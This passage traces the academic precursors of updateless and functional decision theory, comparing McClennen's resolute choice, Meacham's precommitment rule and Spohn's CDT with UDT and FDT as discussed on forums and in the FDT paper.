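In a later answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user listed UDT among reinvented ideas. The user wrote that resolute choice seemed to predate the key ideas of UDT, and that Spohn's version of CDT seemed to predate those of "logical decision theory", a name for theories that treat the agent as an algorithm. Like Greaves, the user wasn't sure how anyone had formally specified either theory.

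McClennen is a weak choice for the first pairing. His resolute chooser doesn't have to maximize expected utility under his prior and, on the usual reading, must actually have made a plan. Meacham's theory is much closer to updateless decision theory. It may have attracted little notice because, as Kollin suggested, Meacham used it mainly to rebut a claim about agents who can't bind themselves and discussed its wider interest in a footnote.

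Schmied reached a similar view in the July 2026 post on commitment theory, calling Meacham's theory "the closest academic relative to FDT". Schmied thought the two theories give the same recommendations, leaving aside how each handles counterfactuals. Schmied placed Fisher, Gauthier and McClennen further from FDT, because an agent who relies on dispositions or plans may have none for a situation he never anticipated, such as Omega's request for $100. Schmied classified Spohn's theory as about counterfactuals, not updating. Schmied admits to not having fully read any of these papers, so these comparisons carry little weight by themselves, but the one about Meacham agrees with Dai and Kollin.

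The FDT paper says in its conclusion that "FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act", which resembles Meacham's earlier rule that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. For Yudkowsky and Soares, this behavior follows from a different rule, which is to choose the best output of one's decision function. The two rules usually agree when the agent could have bound herself in time to affect a prediction, but under the causal version of Meacham's rule, the isolated twins should still defect.
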